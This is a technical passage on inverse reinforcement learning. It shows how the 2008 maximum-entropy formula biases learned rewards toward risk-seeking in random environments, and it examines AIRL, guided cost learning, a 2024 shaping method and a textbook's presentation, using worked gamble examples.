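The source of the error is clearest when the sampler is fully trained. Assume that its entropy bonus counts only the randomness of its actions. It then follows the causal policy for the current reward, and the log of its action probabilities along a trajectory equals total reward minus total luck minus V(s₀). Substituting this into the weight gives

exp(R(ζ)) / ∏π̃(a|s) = exp(V(s₀)) · exp(total luck)

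The weight of a trajectory depends only on how lucky it was. In a deterministic world, luck is always zero, so every trajectory gets the same weight and the correction has no effect. In gamble A, a win has luck of +4 and gets 54.6 times the weight of declining, while a loss gets 0.018 times the weight of declining. These weights raise the sampler's acceptance rate from the correct 26.9% to 90.9%.

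If a learner dropped the weights at this point, it would follow the gradient of the causal method. It can't safely drop them earlier, because an untrained sampler does not yet represent the reward being tested. But when outcomes are random, the weights that correct for an imperfect sampler also introduce the bias.

With few samples, the bias may appear only occasionally. The earlier lottery ticket has a 0.001 chance of +10, and a trained sampler buys it 27.1% of the time. About three quarters of batches of 1,000 trajectories therefore contain no winner, and in those batches the weighted purchase rate stays near 27%. A single winner has a weight of about 59,000, which raises the rate to about 99%. The method could therefore look stable and accurate for many batches before the learned reward suddenly jumps.

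The reward and policy that guided cost learning produces also come from inconsistent models. Suppose the method has unlimited samples from gambles A and B and normalises the weights separately for each. It then learns the same rewards as the exact 2008 likelihood, 0.50 for winning and −0.15 for losing. Its policy, though, was trained in the real world, so it averages over the coin's true odds rather than optimistic ones. With those rewards, the policy accepts A 54.4% of the time and B 60.8% of the time, which is far from the demonstrator's behaviour because the rewards are distorted.

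### Learning by telling trajectories apart

Adversarial methods are based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the chance that a sample is real. In IRL, the generator is a policy and the real samples are demonstrations. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs the density of the real data divided by the sum of the real and generated densities.

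The adversarial version of guided cost learning trains a discriminator on whole trajectories. The discriminator compares exp(score) with the policy's probability of the same trajectory, where the score is the total reward up to a constant. The demonstrator and the policy face the same transition probabilities, so these cancel in the best discriminator. The best score is then the sum of log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy.

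This sum equals the true total reward minus luck and minus a constant, so winning and losing gamble A get the same score, 1 below the score for declining. These scores describe the demonstrator's choices correctly but are wrong as rewards for the two outcomes. The exact 2008 likelihood leads to the same error. Gleave and Toyer report that this version also performs poorly in practice, and point out that comparing entire trajectories can complicate training.

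### Adversarial IRL: the policy and the reward

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, compares single steps instead. Its discriminator is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned score and π is the current policy. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Over a whole trajectory, this is the total score plus the causal entropy, and the policy earns it in the real environment with the real odds.

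If training converges to the ideal solution, the learned policy matches the demonstrator's and f(s,a) equals log π_E(a|s). This result does not require deterministic outcomes. For accepting, f is 1 lower than for declining in gamble A and 2.2 higher in gamble B, and the policy accepts each gamble at the correct rate. AIRL with a score for each state and action can therefore imitate a demonstrator in a random world without the 2008 bias.

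A score for each action doesn't transfer to a gamble with new odds, though, and a transferable reward was the purpose of AIRL. To get one, the method gives f a fixed structure:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is the state reward that the method is meant to recover, h is a potential, and γ is the discount factor. In a deterministic world, g can equal the true reward and h can equal V, because the action could have produced only one next state s'. Gleave and Toyer prove that g then matches the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward depends only on the state, γ is positive, and the dynamics are "decomposable".

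Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state, and an environment is decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states. A grid in which every move goes to a neighbouring cell is not decomposable. If its cells are coloured like a chessboard, all the moves from any one cell lead to cells of the same colour, so no link joins a white cell to a black one. Adding an action that stays in the same cell makes the grid decomposable. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations or Atari games are decomposable.

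Random outcomes undermine this structure. The best score for an action is log π_E(a|s) whichever state follows, so h would have to be the same for every state the action might lead to. In gamble A, that makes winning and losing equally good. Gamble B also requires winning and losing to have equal values, but 3.2 higher relative to declining than in gamble A, so no single h fits both gambles.

Each gamble ends after one step, so the structure reduces to one shared value for winning, one for losing, and a free constant for each gamble. Training converges to about 0.54 for winning and −0.13 for losing. These are close to the values from the exact 2008 likelihood, although AIRL never uses Equation 4.

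| Method, on gambles A and B | Win | Loss | Accepts A | Accepts B | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3 | −5 | 26.9% | 90.0% | 62.5% |
| Guided cost learning | 0.50 | −0.15 | 54.4% | 60.8% | 23% |
| AIRL, one score per state and action | none | none | 26.9% | 90.0% | none |
| AIRL, score depends on the actual next state | 0.54 | −0.13 | 55.2% | 61.7% | 19% |
| AIRL, score averages over next states | 3 | −5 | 26.9% | 90.0% | 62.5% |

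The structure meant to make the reward transferable thus also spoils the imitation. Averaging h over the possible next states before the discriminator uses it fixes this, as the last row shows. The score can then equal log π_E(a|s) in both gambles, but only with the true rewards. Averaging requires the transition probabilities, so the learner must either be given them, which loses the convenience that made sampling attractive, or estimate them from data.

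Another of AIRL's guarantees requires a deterministic world. Gleave and Toyer show that improving the discriminator is equivalent to raising the 2008 method's likelihood if the world is deterministic and f is already the advantage, Q − V, for some reward. They add that f may never have this form during training, so the theorem gives intuition for why AIRL works but does not prove that it converges.

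### Averaging over a learned model

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, build this kind of averaging into AIRL. Their score is

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[φ(s')] − φ(s)

where φ is a potential and the expectation uses a transition model that the learner estimates as it trains. They derive the method from maximum causal entropy. The version that Zhan and colleagues published in June 2026 gives the motivation as the failure of existing theoretical results in random environments.

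Their reward term depends on the action as well as the state, so it has more freedom than is assumed in the last row of the table. If φ is zero everywhere, the reward term could fit the choices by giving a separate score to accepting each gamble, which again gives no value for winning. Averaging therefore makes it possible to learn the correct answer, but training may not reach it.

Their theorems do not close this gap. One shows that the added shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Another bounds how far a reward can move when the transition model is off by ε. For every reward that explains the demonstrations under the true transitions, some reward that explains them under the estimated ones lies within γ/(1 − γ) · |S| · ε · R_max, where |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, 100 states and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99 times R_max, which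 is uninformative because two rewards can never differ by more than twice R_max. The robot simulations that follow use a continuous state space, so the bound is infinite.

### Robots with added noise

The main experiments use five MuJoCo tasks, which are standard simulations of simple robots that balance, hop or run. To make the tasks random, Zhan and colleagues add Gaussian noise, hidden from the agent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each interaction step. They compare their method with AIRL and two other adversarial methods, GAIL and DAC. AIRL and GAIL train for 10 million steps on the three larger tasks, while DAC and the new method train for 1 million. The table gives the best average returns with noise and 100 expert trajectories.

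| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Double pendulum | 108 | 167 | 151 | 95 | 198 |
| Hopper | 1,490 | 2,386 | 2,790 | 993 | 2,821 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,121 | 398 | 556 | 616 | 1,108 |
| Walker2d | 3,295 | 956 | 1,741 | 416 | 3,311 |

The new method does best or ties for best on every task, with clear leads on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. It also uses a tenth as much training as AIRL. The lead is smaller with plentiful data, and with 1,000 trajectories GAIL is slightly ahead on the double pendulum and DAC on Walker2d. The paper's text gives five random seeds per experiment, but its table of settings lists three.

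These results are good for the method but are weak evidence about the trajectory formula's bias. GAIL and DAC use discriminators that take states and actions as input, which can handle random outcomes correctly for the same reason that AIRL's action scores can. Yet DAC has the lowest score on three of the five tasks. On Hopper, which gives one point for each of up to 1,000 steps that the robot stays upright, DAC's score of 993 suggests that the robot stands still. If so, DAC fails by being too cautious, the opposite of the error expected from the 2008 formula.

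AIRL also performs poorly without noise. On the noiseless double pendulum, it scores 355, compared with 9,357 for the expert and 9,324 for GAIL. AIRL's returns with and without noise show no sign that randomness hurts it in particular.

| Task, with 1,000 expert trajectories | AIRL's return relative to the expert, no noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4% | 107% |
| Hopper | 104% | 181% |
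| HalfCheetah | 24% | 64% |
| Walker2d | 80% | 93% |

AIRL does better relative to the expert with noise than without it on all four tasks. Noise doesn't necessarily help AIRL, because it makes the experts much weaker and therefore easier to match. But a bias that appears only when outcomes are random should have made AIRL do worse relative to the expert, unless something else outweighed it.

Zhan and colleagues' ablation, which removes one component to measure its effect, leaves the same question open. On noisy Hopper with 1,000 trajectories, the full method scores 2,799. It scores 2,695 without the artificial trajectories from its transition model, while DAC, which uses no shaping, scores 2,007. The new score therefore helps compared with DAC. Isolating the bias would require comparing averaging over next states with using the actual next state, with everything else equal. The closest available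 figure is AIRL's 2,744 on the same task, slightly above the version without artificial trajectories. But AIRL had ten times the training steps and a different learning algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the bias either.

Hopper has another drawback as a test of learned rewards. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that giving the robot a fixed positive reward until it falls is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping. Many implementations treat the reward after an episode ends as zero, and some reward networks can only produce positive numbers, so a robot may learn to stay upright whatever the demonstrations contain. Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes to avoid this.

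In a separate test on the single pendulum, Zhan and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 0.7. Their method's return fell from 1,000 to 473, while the expert's fell from 1,000 to 271. They did not run the other methods at these noise levels, so the test doesn't show which method is most affected by randomness.

The experiments also included two Atari games, which are random because the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action. The learners got ten expert trajectories and trained for 400,000 steps. On Space Invaders, the new method scored 323, a version of AIRL adapted to images scored 148, and the expert scored 446. On BattleZone, they scored 14,400, 1,200 and 22,300 respectively. For these games, the new method processed the images with a learned world model, and AIRL did not have one. The large gap on BattleZone may be due more to that advantage than to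 any difference in how the methods treat chance.

### Two models on one gridworld

A smaller experiment, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), comes closer to isolating the effect. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia infer tasks instead of numerical rewards. A task is a yes-or-no condition on the whole trajectory, such as reaching a recharging tile without touching lava. They score each candidate task by how probable the demonstrations would be from an agent pursuing it, compared with an agent acting at random.

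Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia directly compare their causal model with their own earlier model, which adapts the 2008 approach. They test both on a single demonstration in a gridworld where the agent slips with probability 1/32 at each step. In this demonstration, the agent acts to achieve the goal but fails because it slips. In both cases, they assume that the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time.

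The causal model makes the full task more than three times as likely as random behaviour or either of two partial tasks, avoiding lava and reaching the tile. The older model ranks the full task last, with a relative log-likelihood of −3.17, practically tied with reaching the tile at −3.16 and below avoiding lava at −2.83. More importantly, all three values are negative, so under the older model, random behaviour is a better explanation than any of the tasks.

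When only success earns a reward, Equation 4 counts every failed attempt as evidence against the task, however well the agent aimed. It takes a trajectory's probability under random action, multiplies it by exp(reward), and divides it by the average of exp(reward) over random trajectories. For a failure, exp(reward) is exactly 1, while the average is above 1 if success has a positive reward, so the equation makes the failure less probable than it would be under random action. The causal model scores each action by the probabilities of its outcomes at that moment, so a sensible action followed by a slip can still count in the task's favour.

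An unlucky failure makes the goal look unwanted here, through the same error that made losing look harmless in the two gambles, where losses were unavoidable. The comparison changes only the model of behaviour, with the same world and data, so it is much cleaner evidence than the robot experiments. It is also very small, with one demonstration and four explanations.

The main experiment uses six demonstrations, one of which fails because the agent keeps slipping. The task has an added rule that a wet agent must dry off before recharging. The causal model ranks the full task first, with a relative log-likelihood of 27. The second-ranked task, at 15, leaves out the lava rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia did not run the older model on these demonstrations, so the result supports the causal model but does not compare it with the older one.

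### Policies that aim for high returns

The same mistake can occur in methods that don't infer rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a family of methods that turn reinforcement learning into imitation of past trajectories with known rewards. Some imitate only the trajectories with the highest total reward, or return. Others train a policy to predict the action from the state and the return, then give it a high return as input when choosing actions.

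Both methods fail on the demonstrator's record of gamble A. The top 10% of trajectories are all wins, so a policy that imitates them always accepts and earns −1 on average, which is worse than the demonstrator's −0.27. A policy trained on returns also always accepts when given a target return of +3, since every past +3 followed an acceptance. It does better with a target of 0, because it then declines and earns 0. If the choice were instead among three buttons that gave +3, 0 and −5 with certainty, a target of +3 would earn +3 every time.

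Weighting each trajectory by exp(return) is a milder version of the same filter. It raises the acceptance rate from 26.9% to 78.7%, the rate relative entropy IRL would predict with the demonstrator as its baseline.

The textbook also covers weighting each action by its advantage, which handles the gamble correctly. Relative to the demonstrator's average, a win is worth 3.27 more and a loss 4.73 less. With a fair coin, these average to −0.73, so the learner becomes less likely to accept. Good and bad luck average out because the weight is linear in the return, whereas an exponential weight or a cut-off counts good luck far more heavily than bad. The book does not draw this distinction or mention luck, but says that conditioning on outcomes often improves performance in practice.

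### How a current textbook presents the formula

The same book, forthcoming from Cambridge University Press, teaches the 2008 method as one of three approaches to IRL. It correctly restricts the exp(total reward) formula to deterministic environments. For random ones, it gives Equation 4, with the reward weights to be found by maximum likelihood. The section does not warn about risk-seeking or mention causal entropy. For further reading on imitation learning, the chapter recommends *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, which presents causal entropy as the remedy.

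The book's notation can lead to a second error. The book defines the normalising constant Z for the deterministic case, as the sum of exp(total reward) over all trajectories, and then uses the same symbol in the formula for random worlds, where the sum should include the transition probabilities. Applying the method to gambles A and B with the correct sum again gives the exact 2008 likelihood's rewards. Using the printed definition instead gives 0.13 for winning and −1.31 for losing.

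A planner using the rewards from the printed definition accepts a gamble only if the chance of winning is above 91%, so it turns down gamble B. The true threshold is 62.5%.
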